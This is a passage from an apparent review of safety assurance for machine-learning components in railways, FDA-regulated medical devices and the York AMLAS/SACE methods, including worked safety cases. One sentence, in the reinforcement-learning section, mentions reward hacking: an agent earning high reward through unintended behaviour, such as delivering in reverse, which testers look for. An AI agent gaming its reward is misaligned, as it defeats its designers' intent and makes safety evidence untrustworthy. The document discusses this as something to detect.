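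The safety engineers still have to revise the safety argument. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima divide this work into finding the affected parts and updating them. They reviewed 26 approaches, most supported by software tools, and rated 17 as liable to flag parts that a change has not affected. Such false alarms waste effort when conventional code changes, but retraining a network can alter any of its behaviour, so every claim about that behaviour should be flagged. A more precise tool would therefore save work mainly in the rest of the safety case. In the trolley example, the claim "the train detects people on the track" and every claim that depends on it lose their support until the new results arrive.

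An independent assessor then reviews the revised case. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of the EN 50129 standard on safety cases for signalling electronics, already allows a modified part of a system to comply with the current edition while the rest complies with the previous one. This doesn't settle how much of the case an assessor must reread after each retraining. If the assessor must reread all of it, the loop will run no faster than the old process.

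### Results of safe.trAIn

The project turned the proposal into an automated pipeline and a virtual test field. Its members also wrote an example safety case for certain functions and had it assessed. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe how they organised the argument around 22 "AI safety concerns", such as wrong labels or a lack of robustness. For each concern, engineers break the problem down for the particular train, set a requirement they can check, and assign the evidence to a phase of the process. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through three of the concerns for a component that marks the track pixels in camera images.

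Zeller and Schnitzer found suitable methods for most of the list, though experts still have to judge some of the results and set many of the thresholds. The project could not show that it had controlled four concerns:

- Synthetic data: nobody has adequately shown that the gap between simulated and real images is harmless.
- Corner cases: developers need a way to find the rare, difficult situations within an ODD, and a reliable detector for situations outside it.
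- Uncertainty: the project did not address how to control the different kinds of uncertainty in a model's output.
- Data drift: monitoring methods exist, but the project did not apply them to its train.

These gaps affect the trolley example at almost every step. Because obstacles are rare, testers need simulation, but they lack evidence that it is realistic enough. The case for frequent updates also assumes that operators will notice when conditions change, yet drift monitoring is among the least tested parts of the process. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Multisensor Dataset for AI-Based Environment Perception Published* (2025) announced a dataset with over seven million annotated recordings of real train journeys. The dataset could reduce the need for synthetic images, although ordinary journeys will still contain few people with trolleys.

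### The missing rail standard

In 2023, Zeller and colleagues wrote that no rail standard existed for assessing systems with learned components, so nobody knew what requirements a safety argument had to meet. In their final report on DIN's part of the *Safe.trAIn* project, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) still found no concrete standards for AI-based perception.

The project produced two specifications. DIN SPEC 99004 gives rail developers a common scheme for describing an ODD, which would help them record a change such as the trolleys. DIN SPEC 99002, *Terminology*, defines terms but excludes safety and sets no requirements for test data or validation. Another DIN specification, on how well humans drive trains, does not set the performance values a driverless train would need for authorisation. The 1 percent limit is therefore still the project's own figure.

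CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, is amending the rail software standard EN 50716. Its April 2026 draft, *Railway Applications*, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. If a learned function needs a safety integrity level (SIL), developers must write the model's program and its training algorithm according to the standard. For the learned behaviour, the draft acknowledges the problems of traceability and incomplete training data but does not resolve them. Much of the new text covers using AI as a development tool, for example to generate code or test cases.

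CENELEC says it is not relaxing the existing rules because AI standards for safety-critical uses are immature. This caution is defensible, since a premature standard could allow methods with the four gaps that safe.trAIn found. But it also gives rail developers little reason to complete an expensive safety case, because they don't know what an assessor will accept, and without completed cases there is little practice to standardise.

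### Trials on two trains

The safe.trAIn project developed its driverless train only on paper and in simulation. A separate project, AutomatedTrain, equipped two real trains between July 2023 and September 2026. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) reports that one of them, a Siemens Mireo, drove itself from a siding to a platform at a test centre at up to 40 km/h, and could sound its horn or brake for obstacles. The other, from the Stuttgart S-Bahn, carried an object detection system in shadow mode on the public network.

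Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* concludes that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. The trial supports this for short, slow trips between a depot and a station. Assuming a half-second delay and braking at 1 m/s², a train needs 67 metres to stop from 40 km/h but 776 metres from 140 km/h, the top speed of the S-Bahn train. A passenger train at full speed would therefore have to recognise a person more than ten times as far away.

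The Stuttgart train also underwent a change assessment under Regulation 402/2013, the EU's common method for assessing risk in rail. Under this method, an operator first identifies which changes affect safety and then decides whether any of them are "significant", considering factors such as novelty, complexity and the consequences of failure. *Umrüstung eines S-Bahn Elektrotriebzuges der BR 430 für das Förderprojekt AutomatedTrain* (Weinbeer, Lehnert and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that the assessment examined 50 points, many of which affected safety but none of which was significant. A driver remained in charge, and the new equipment had no access to the train's controls. The result therefore supports the claim that the train can safely carry the equipment on a public line, but not that the equipment can safely drive it.

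Independent assessment of the driverless system also stopped well short of approval. TÜV Süd assessed the work on phases 1 to 5 of the rail lifecycle, which cover the system's requirements and architecture, but acceptance of the finished system comes in phase 10. At the trade fair where the partners presented the results, the head of OTIV, which makes driver assistance systems, said that an enormous amount of work on authorisation remained (Boursorama, *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA*, 2026). A follow-up project, RemODtrAIn, has the more modest aim of using AI obstacle detection to support the remote control of trains in depots (Railways Africa, *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations*, 2025).

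### Phases covered

The 2023 process gets no grade above "named" because it offers techniques but no pass criteria. AutomatedTrain does not raise the grades because its partners do not report using this process or reassessing the safety of a retrained model. Zeller and colleagues leave out decommissioning because they think machine learning does not change that phase, but they overlook cases where a model is withdrawn from trains that stay in service.

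| Phase | 2023 process | With the results of safe.trAIn |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Named | Demonstrated on paper: safety goals and the 1 percent limit |
| Requirements and architecture | Named | Demonstrated on paper, in the example safety case |
| Data | Named | Guided, except for synthetic data |
| Model design and training | Named | Guided |
| Verification and validation | Named | Demonstrated for parts of the perception system, without corner cases |
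| Integration and release | Named | Guided: tests on the target hardware, with a limit on response time |
| Operation, monitoring and change | Named | Demonstrated for the detection of unknown objects only |
| Retirement | Not covered | Not covered |

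## Medical devices: approving changes before they are made

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can get changes approved before making them. It submits a plan describing the changes and the tests each must pass, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review. Rail developers, by contrast, do not yet know how much of a safety case an assessor must reread each time they retrain a model.

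### Two standards and three routes to market

ISO 14971 describes risk management for all medical devices. Manufacturers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare each risk with limits they have set themselves. They add controls where a risk is too high, weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to patients, and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. For software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest X-rays, a missed tube is a hazard because a tube in the airway can deliver liquid food into a lung. A false alarm is also a hazard if it delays the reading of another patient's X-ray.

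IEC 62304 covers the software lifecycle, from planning and requirements through testing to maintenance. It sorts software into classes A to C by how badly a failure could injure someone, and sets stricter requirements for the higher classes. It does not cover validation of the finished device, and it has no phase for training data. A team could therefore follow it for the code that runs a neural network without checking whether the training images represent the hospital's patients. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a relevant standard is not automatically a legal requirement in every country. US law requires a quality management system, and since February 2026 the FDA's rule on such systems has incorporated a third standard, ISO 13485.

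Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. Significant changes generally need a new submission, which is a poor fit for models that developers expect to retrain.

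### The predetermined change control plan

In 2019, the FDA proposed approving planned changes to a device before they are made, and Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts (FDA, 2025).

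In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, the feeding-tube software moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer has validated it only for particular X-ray machines and now wants to retrain it to find more misplaced tubes and work with other machines. Suppose its sensitivity, the share of misplaced tubes it flags, is 90 percent (an invented figure).

The description of modifications would list both changes, with a target such as 94 percent sensitivity and a minimum specification for the new machines. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the model, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

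The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four kinds of work:

- Data management: where new images come from, who decides whether a tube is misplaced, and how the manufacturer keeps test images away from the developers. Test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a new round, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the images.
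- Performance evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks.
- Update procedures: how the new version reaches hospitals, what users learn about it, and how the manufacturer monitors it.

The pass mark largely determines how much data a change needs. Suppose that sensitivity on the new machines may be at most 5 percentage points lower than on the old ones. The manufacturer wants 95 percent confidence in the result, and an 80 percent chance of passing if the software works equally well on both. It then needs about

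n ≈ 12.4 p(1 − p)/Δ²

misplaced tubes from each group of machines, where p is the sensitivity and Δ the permitted loss. With p = 0.9 and Δ = 0.05, that is about 450. If one X-ray in 20 shows a misplaced tube, the manufacturer has to collect about 9,000 X-rays from the new machines. Halving the permitted loss would quadruple the number. The FDA sets no general margin, so the strictness of a plan depends on what the manufacturer proposes and the reviewers accept.

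Manufacturers also have to test each new version against two older ones, the original device and the most recent update. If they tested it only against the most recent update, five updates in a row could each lower sensitivity by 2 percentage points, taking it from 90 to 80 percent without failing a test. If they tested it only against the original, an update could undo all the gains from earlier updates and still pass.

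A version that fails the test must not go into use, and the manufacturer records the failure. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This exception needs close oversight because repeating the test makes it easier to pass by luck. A model just bad enough to deserve rejection has a 5 percent chance of passing one such test, but a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts.

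In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Higher sensitivity may cause more false alarms, so that the software prioritizes X-rays that show nothing urgent. The two changes can also interact. Training on images from new machines may make the model worse on images from the old ones, and tests on the new machines alone would not reveal the decline.

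### Which changes need a new submission

The table applies the FDA's rules to the feeding-tube software. The rows on retraining, new machines and collapsed lungs come from the agency's own version of this example. The other rows adapt its examples of software for ventilators and skin lesions.

| Change | New submission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new X-rays and reach the target sensitivity | No | The plan lists the change, and the model passed |
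| Add an X-ray machine that meets the specification and passes the test | No | The plan lists the change, and the model passed |
| Retrain as planned, but use a different method to decide which tubes are misplaced | Yes | The manufacturer did not follow the protocol |
| Accept CT scans as well as X-rays | Yes | The plan does not include this kind of image |
| Also flag collapsed lungs | Yes | The software has a new purpose |
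| Show results directly to patients | Yes | New users bring risks that the plan does not address |

In the FDA's example, the software detects collapsed lungs with the same sensitivity and specificity as misplaced tubes, but the manufacturer still has to submit the new use for review because the reviewers never considered it. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the FDA to take legal action, including seizing it.

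The FDA does not intend to re-review changes that followed the plan, even when the manufacturer later submits the device again for another reason. Under the 510(k) rules, a competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that existed before the planned changes. The modified version becomes a valid predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

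The method works best for changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as a new X-ray machine with a known specification. It would have been a poor fit for the shopping trolley on the railway line, which was hard to foresee. The EU AI Act already allows change plans, and an EU proposal would add them to medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that developers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate changes when they apply. The objection is sound, but routine retraining and new equipment are predictable, and approving them in advance leaves reviewers more time for unforeseen changes.

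At least one manufacturer has published an account of an update made under a plan approved in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The plan required the new version to meet the same statistical endpoints for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and compared the two versions within subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not inferior.

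Predetermined change control plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised that year, or 17 percent, had one, and 15 of them were radiology devices. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, so the share may have risen since. Some manufacturers without a plan may also not have intended any significant changes.

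### Lifecycle guidance, still a draft

A change plan deals with later versions of a device. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft covering the whole lifecycle, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA says its recommendations extend from design and development to deployment and maintenance. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, they include risk assessment, data management, performance validation, and plans for detecting data drift and responding to safety problems after release. The draft also has an appendix on usability and a sample "model card", a short standard description of a model.

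The FDA's page still labels the document "Not for implementation". The agency gave the final version second-tier priority on its fiscal 2026 list, which means it will publish it if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

A manufacturer with a change plan has final guidance on how to monitor its updates. Because of the delay, a manufacturer that never intends to change its model has only draft guidance on monitoring drift, though it must still report serious incidents like any device maker. Yet a fixed model is the one that will gradually become outdated as patients or equipment change.

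### Recalls and missing clinical studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3 percent) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Forty-three percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Some devices were recalled many times, so the 43 percent figure makes early failure look more widespread than it was. About 97 percent of the devices had no recall in their first year.

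Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. A fault has to be found before it leads to a recall, so the higher odds may also arise because large companies sell more units and have more staff looking for faults.

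A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support to the link with clinical validation. It followed 903 devices authorised between 1995 and August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled, and modelled the time to recall, adjusting for more than 30 other characteristics. The last column below gives its estimates for a typical radiology device with no reported problems.

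| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

The raw recall rate is three times as high for devices without a study as for those with one, but the modelled risk is only a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information is associated with a higher risk of recall, but their hazard ratio of 1.39 has an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect. They counted a factor as raising the risk if its modelled probability of doing so was at least 80 percent, which is a lenient threshold.

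Hardware probably explains part of the difference. Devices that combine software with equipment had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for standalone software, and they made up 29 of the 43 recalled devices. Some of these recalls may have involved a sensor or a power supply rather than the model. The two studies also used overlapping lists of FDA devices, so they are not independent. Missing validation is a plausible warning sign, but neither study shows that a clinical study would have prevented a recall.

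Reports of clinical studies may also give little detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, found a description of the study design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study.

### Monitoring after release

Ren and colleagues also searched for reports of problems in the FDA's adverse-event database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so a hospital that relied on these public sources would have had no warning about those devices. The search matched reports by manufacturer and device name, so it may have missed some.

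Where reports existed, the most common problem among recalled devices was usage, meaning that people used the device in ways the manufacturer had not expected. Of the 31 devices with such reports, 12 had been recalled. This suggests that tests on stored images miss part of the risk. For example, a radiologist who starts to treat the bottom of the queue as safe changes how the feeding-tube software works in practice, even though the model is the same. The figures do not establish that misuse led to the recalls, partly because the analysis does not separate reports made before a recall from those made after it.

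These findings point to a gap between the phases the rules cover and the work manufacturers can be shown to have done, and much of that gap comes from the rules themselves. The 510(k) route does not require prospective tests on patients, so manufacturers can skip them without breaking any rule. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three devices were tested for their effect on patients' health. Many devices may still be accurate, but accuracy alone does not show that patients do better.

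The gap is harder to measure for monitoring, because manufacturers may track their models closely and keep the results private, and neither recall study looked inside a company. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years, so the work in this phase evidently continues well after a fault is found.

### Locked models and online learning

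A locked model stays the same until its manufacturer releases an update. Most of the FDA's guidance on change plans suits such models, because people can retrain them, test them and decide whether to release them. The guidance also covers automatic updates, including continuous learning. The FDA says it will consider plans for these updates and notes that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change and recommends that they discuss the details with the agency in advance. None of the six example devices in the guidance updates its own model.

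This is still more open than aviation, where EASA and the FAA want to begin with frozen models. However, *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorised plan does not allow unrestricted autonomous learning or replacement of the model.

The need for test data may limit online learning more than regulation does. Suppose the feeding-tube software learned separately at each hospital from the radiologists' corrections. A hospital with 20 relevant X-rays a day would see about one misplaced tube a day, so it would need about 15 months to collect the 450 required for a single test. Testing on a central set of images would be quicker, but it could not show how well each model worked on its own hospital's patients. Without less strict pass marks or far more data, such a system would in practice receive only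 occasional updates, much like a locked model.

Cost is another reason to keep models locked. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that manufacturers in the EU often sell devices with static models because a new assessment is expensive.

Generative AI complicates regulation because a device may depend on a large model from another company. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not set policy and that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical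 Devices* (2026). This trade-off makes sense only if monitoring finds problems early, and the recall data give little reason to assume that existing public reporting does.

### Phases covered

The grades are based on the two standards and the change plan together. The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance does not count until it is final. As in the road and aviation tables, "guided" includes phases in which manufacturers set their own limits and then check them.

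| Phase | Depth | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | Guided | ISO 14971, with limits on risk that the manufacturer sets |
| Requirements and architecture | Guided for planned changes | Performance targets, each linked to a test; otherwise named in IEC 62304 |
| Data | Guided for planned changes | Rules for collecting, labelling and separating data |
| Model design and training | Demonstrated for retraining | Fibresolve |
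| Verification and validation | Demonstrated for an updated model | Fibresolve, with endpoints fixed in advance |
| Integration and release | Guided for planned changes | Tests of the whole device and update procedures |
| Operation, monitoring and change | Demonstrated for a planned change; monitoring only named | Fibresolve; no general pass mark for monitoring |
| Retirement | Named | ISO 14971 extends to decommissioning and disposal |

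## AMLAS and SACE: safety cases for learned components and autonomous systems

Researchers at the University of York have written two methods that are not specific to one industry, unlike those in the last four sections. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a single learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, and SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole machine around it. Both guide developers in building a safety case and supply argument patterns with blanks for the details of a particular system.

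### The six AMLAS stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the assurance work into six stages that run alongside development. AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, which engineers must already have derived by analysing the hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Claim it supports in the safety case |
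|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, the component and the environment | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are valid | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the original ones |
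| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | Data requirements; separate development, internal test and verification data | The data are good enough to build and test the model |
| 4. Learning | Measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The developers built the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Independent test results or proofs | The model meets each requirement |
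| 6. Deployment | The model, system requirements and operating scenarios | Integration test results and a log of expected errors | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in use |

In the first stage, engineers state what the component must achieve without mentioning machine learning. They can set a lower target if a radar or a person provides a backup, but they must allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

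In the second stage, developers turn this into numerical requirements. These always cover performance, such as accuracy, and robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Overall accuracy is not enough, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more harmful than misreading it as 30 mph, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

Data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight degrees of occlusion. Few practical datasets will contain all 16,856 combinations, so developers have to identify and justify the gaps.

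The people who build the model do not see the verification data. A separate team uses the data to look for realistic ways the model fails. Every requirement needs at least one test or mathematical proof. Proofs need careful interpretation, because a guarantee that the output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 is of little use in predicting how the model will perform in rain.

Evidence from the fifth stage directly supports the claim that the model meets a requirement. The third and fourth stages mainly provide reasons to trust that evidence. For example, if the test images had leaked into the training data, a good test score would provide very little support for the claim.

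### SACE and the system around the component

Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, start from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They split this into two claims, one for operation inside the context the system was designed for and one for when it ends up outside. An invented driverless shuttle, meant only for clear weather, illustrates the eight stages:

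1. Operating context: engineers define what the shuttle may decide for itself, the conditions it may drive in and the scenarios it will meet.
2. Hazardous scenarios: they examine its decisions and find that it might drive fast past a parked van that hides a child.
3. Safe operating concept: they specify behaviour that controls the hazard, such as slowing down near parked vehicles.
4. Safety requirements: they derive requirements for the shuttle's parts.
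5. Design: they justify the design against those requirements.
6. Hazardous failures: they look for failures the design makes possible, such as mud covering the camera and the laser scanner at once.
7. Operation outside the context: they show that the shuttle recognises fog and can stop safely or hand over to a person.
8. Verification: they test the subsystems and then the whole shuttle.

In SACE, engineers repeat the work on requirements, design and failures at each level of detail, then continue with AMLAS when they reach a learned component. SACE therefore supplies the hazard analysis that AMLAS lacks. But it assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, so neither method helps developers decide how many injuries to tolerate.

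### From a missed pedestrian to a test result

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They used ISO 21448 rather than SACE at the system level and found that ISO 21448 and AMLAS were compatible.

The simulated car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that do not resemble the training data. One branch of the safety argument looks like this:

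| Step | Content for SMIRK | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The system misses a pedestrian and does not brake | Input |
| System requirement | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | Input |
| Component requirement | Identify pedestrians less than four seconds from a collision | Scoping and requirements |
| Measurable requirement | Miss pedestrians within 50 metres at a rate of at most 7% | Requirements |
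| Data requirement | Include all types of pedestrian in the ODD, at 10 to 100 metres | Data |
| Model | An object detector trained on three simulated people and a cylinder | Learning |
| Test evidence | 2,927 misses in 92,592 new images (3.2%) | Verification |
| System evidence | The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but still hit the pedestrian in two | Deployment |

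A second branch covers braking for no reason, which the team rated as almost impossible for a driver to counteract. The first network alone produced 330 false detections within 80 metres, or 0.21 percent of images, which exceeded the limit of 0.1 percent. Adding the anomaly detector reduced them to 23, or 0.015 percent. But the anomaly detector also rejected real pedestrians, and misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

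Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Over 90 percent of the additional misses involved a male road worker, one of the three people in the verification images. If each person appeared equally often at close range, the component missed him in 8 to 9 percent of those images, so it met the 7 percent limit only on average. The team checked the limits separately for children, but not for him. SMIRK also keeps treating an object as an anomaly after rejecting it once, so a single wrong rejection could prevent braking altogether.

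The other problem is that the requirement and the test results use different limits for misses in quick succession. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, but the test results use a limit of 3 percent. The measured share was 2.3 percent, so it meets only the looser limit.

Neither problem caused a failure in the driving scenarios, four of which included the road worker. But the tests covered only 25 pedestrian scenarios and 25 variants with slightly altered numbers. Even if these were a random sample of real encounters, 50 successes would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the brake fails to engage in less than about 6 percent of such encounters. The team published its code, data and evidence, so outsiders can check this, which is a good argument for open safety cases.

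The 7 percent limit is probably the weakest part of the argument. Borg and colleagues based it on earlier research. They took a related accuracy target of 93 percent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed in tests that it worked for SMIRK. They did not derive either figure from a tolerable number of collisions.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) outlines how to derive a requirement for a stop-sign detector. Engineers start from how many signs a careful human driver misses per 1,000 miles and estimate how many signs the car will encounter. They then work out how many images of each sign the car needs to stop in time. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95 percent of images.

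Two detectors that both score 95 percent can differ greatly in how often they miss a sign completely. Suppose the camera takes ten images of each sign. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing a sign in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But a detector that recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every image and never recognises the twentieth, perhaps because a branch hides it, also scores 95 percent. A requirement for consecutive images, like the one for SMIRK, is therefore essential.

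Paterson and colleagues then combine three requirements, for missed signs, false detections and position, into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score must hold across 1,728 combinations of levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage. Developers have to show that 0.90 is high enough to satisfy all three original requirements, which is difficult because a good result on one can offset a poor result on another. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) survey how such requirements are specified and caution that traditional approaches may not suit machine learning.

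### Applications by the York team and by others

Borg and colleagues believe they were the first to apply AMLAS comprehensively and independently of the York team that developed it, although that team gave them a workshop on the method. In 2020, Gauerhof and several of the York researchers had applied parts of AMLAS to pedestrian detection at crossings.

The SMIRK team acknowledges several limits to its case. The simulator contains only what someone adds to it, so the network saw very few non-pedestrian objects. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and the anomaly detector was too unreliable to use within 10 metres. Borg and colleagues expect the data and deployment stages to change most for a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. For a commercial product, an assessor would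 need that record to judge whether the testers were independent.

A second outside team, Sivakumar and colleagues, wrote a safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on the QCar, a physical research vehicle. Using a real vehicle made this test more realistic in one respect than a simulator test. However, the team applied three AMLAS stages to a component that already existed, so AMLAS could not influence how the developers had trained it.

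Paterson and colleagues also report uses in healthcare and aerospace, and say that AMLAS has supported policy and industry guidance for defence, healthcare and road vehicles. The original guidance takes many of its examples from medicine. In one, a model for predicting kidney failure was trained on data that came 93.6 percent from men, although doctors would use it for women too. A requirement for balanced data should have prevented this, and it applies equally to the kidney model and to a pedestrian detector.

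Methods based on safety cases are also more useful in industries where someone asks for safety cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found that practitioners and standards bodies in mining, agriculture and manufacturing almost completely neglected safety cases. A maker of farm robots could still use AMLAS to organise its testing, but might have no assessor who expects the finished argument.

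### What reinforcement learning changed

AMLAS is meant mainly for supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Paterson and colleagues add that they are not primarily concerned with generative AI. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues thought the guidance might also help with reinforcement learning, particularly the parts on safety requirements and data. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues tested this idea in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). Their team, also from York and including Hawkins, calls its version AMLAS-RL.

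Scoping stayed the same, and the data stage changed most. The agent creates its own data as it acts, so developers cannot divide a finished dataset into three and instead write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The four data properties now apply largely to the simulator and how the agent explores it. For example, accuracy means the simulator reproduces real physics, and completeness means it covers the operating environment.

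The other stages needed smaller changes. Developers usually cannot label a single action as safe or unsafe because its effect depends on what follows, so the requirements apply to whole sequences of actions. The development log must include the reward function. Testers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through unintended behaviour, such as making every delivery in reverse.

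Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination before running out of energy, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The reward function gave credit for progress and subtracted 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A separate team then verified the trained agent.

| Requirement | 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle | Mathematical model of the agent |
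|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the destination in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The agent seemed to pass the random trials, but missed two of the three targets when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advised returning to the data stage to revise the three plans. The agent never reached deployment, so they describe that stage but do not demonstrate it.

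The targeted trials revealed a weakness that the average did not show, as verification should. With 500 trials, the 95 percent margin of error on the success rate is about 4 percentage points, so the agent's pass in the random trials, at 60.8 percent, does not establish that its true success rate is above 60 percent. Confirming that would take around 10,000 trials if the true rate were 60.8 percent. For the same reason, the 57.6 percent result does not prove that the agent falls short of 60 percent when it starts near the obstacle.

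The requirement on unsafe zones has a more basic problem, because it limits the agent to 20 steps in the zones in each mission, but the test results are averaged over missions. An agent that spent no steps in the zones on half its missions and 31 steps on the other half would have the same average as this one and break the requirement half the time. The developers needed to measure the share of missions in which the agent exceeded 20 steps.

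AMLAS-RL suggests that a method can be fairly independent of domain and still depend on the type of AI. AMLAS's stage order and argument structure carried over to reinforcement learning, but its instructions for producing evidence did not. Imrie and colleagues suspect that the data and learning stages overlap, because the reward function affects which situations the agent explores and therefore what data it learns from. They plan to repeat the example with a physical robot.

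### Operation, retraining and retirement

AMLAS requires developers to plan for operation before release. The system must monitor the model's inputs and outputs and respond safely if an assumption fails, for example by returning control to the driver when it gets too dark for the camera. The safety case also needs evidence that the component continues to behave safely in service, but AMLAS refers readers to other guidance for that part.

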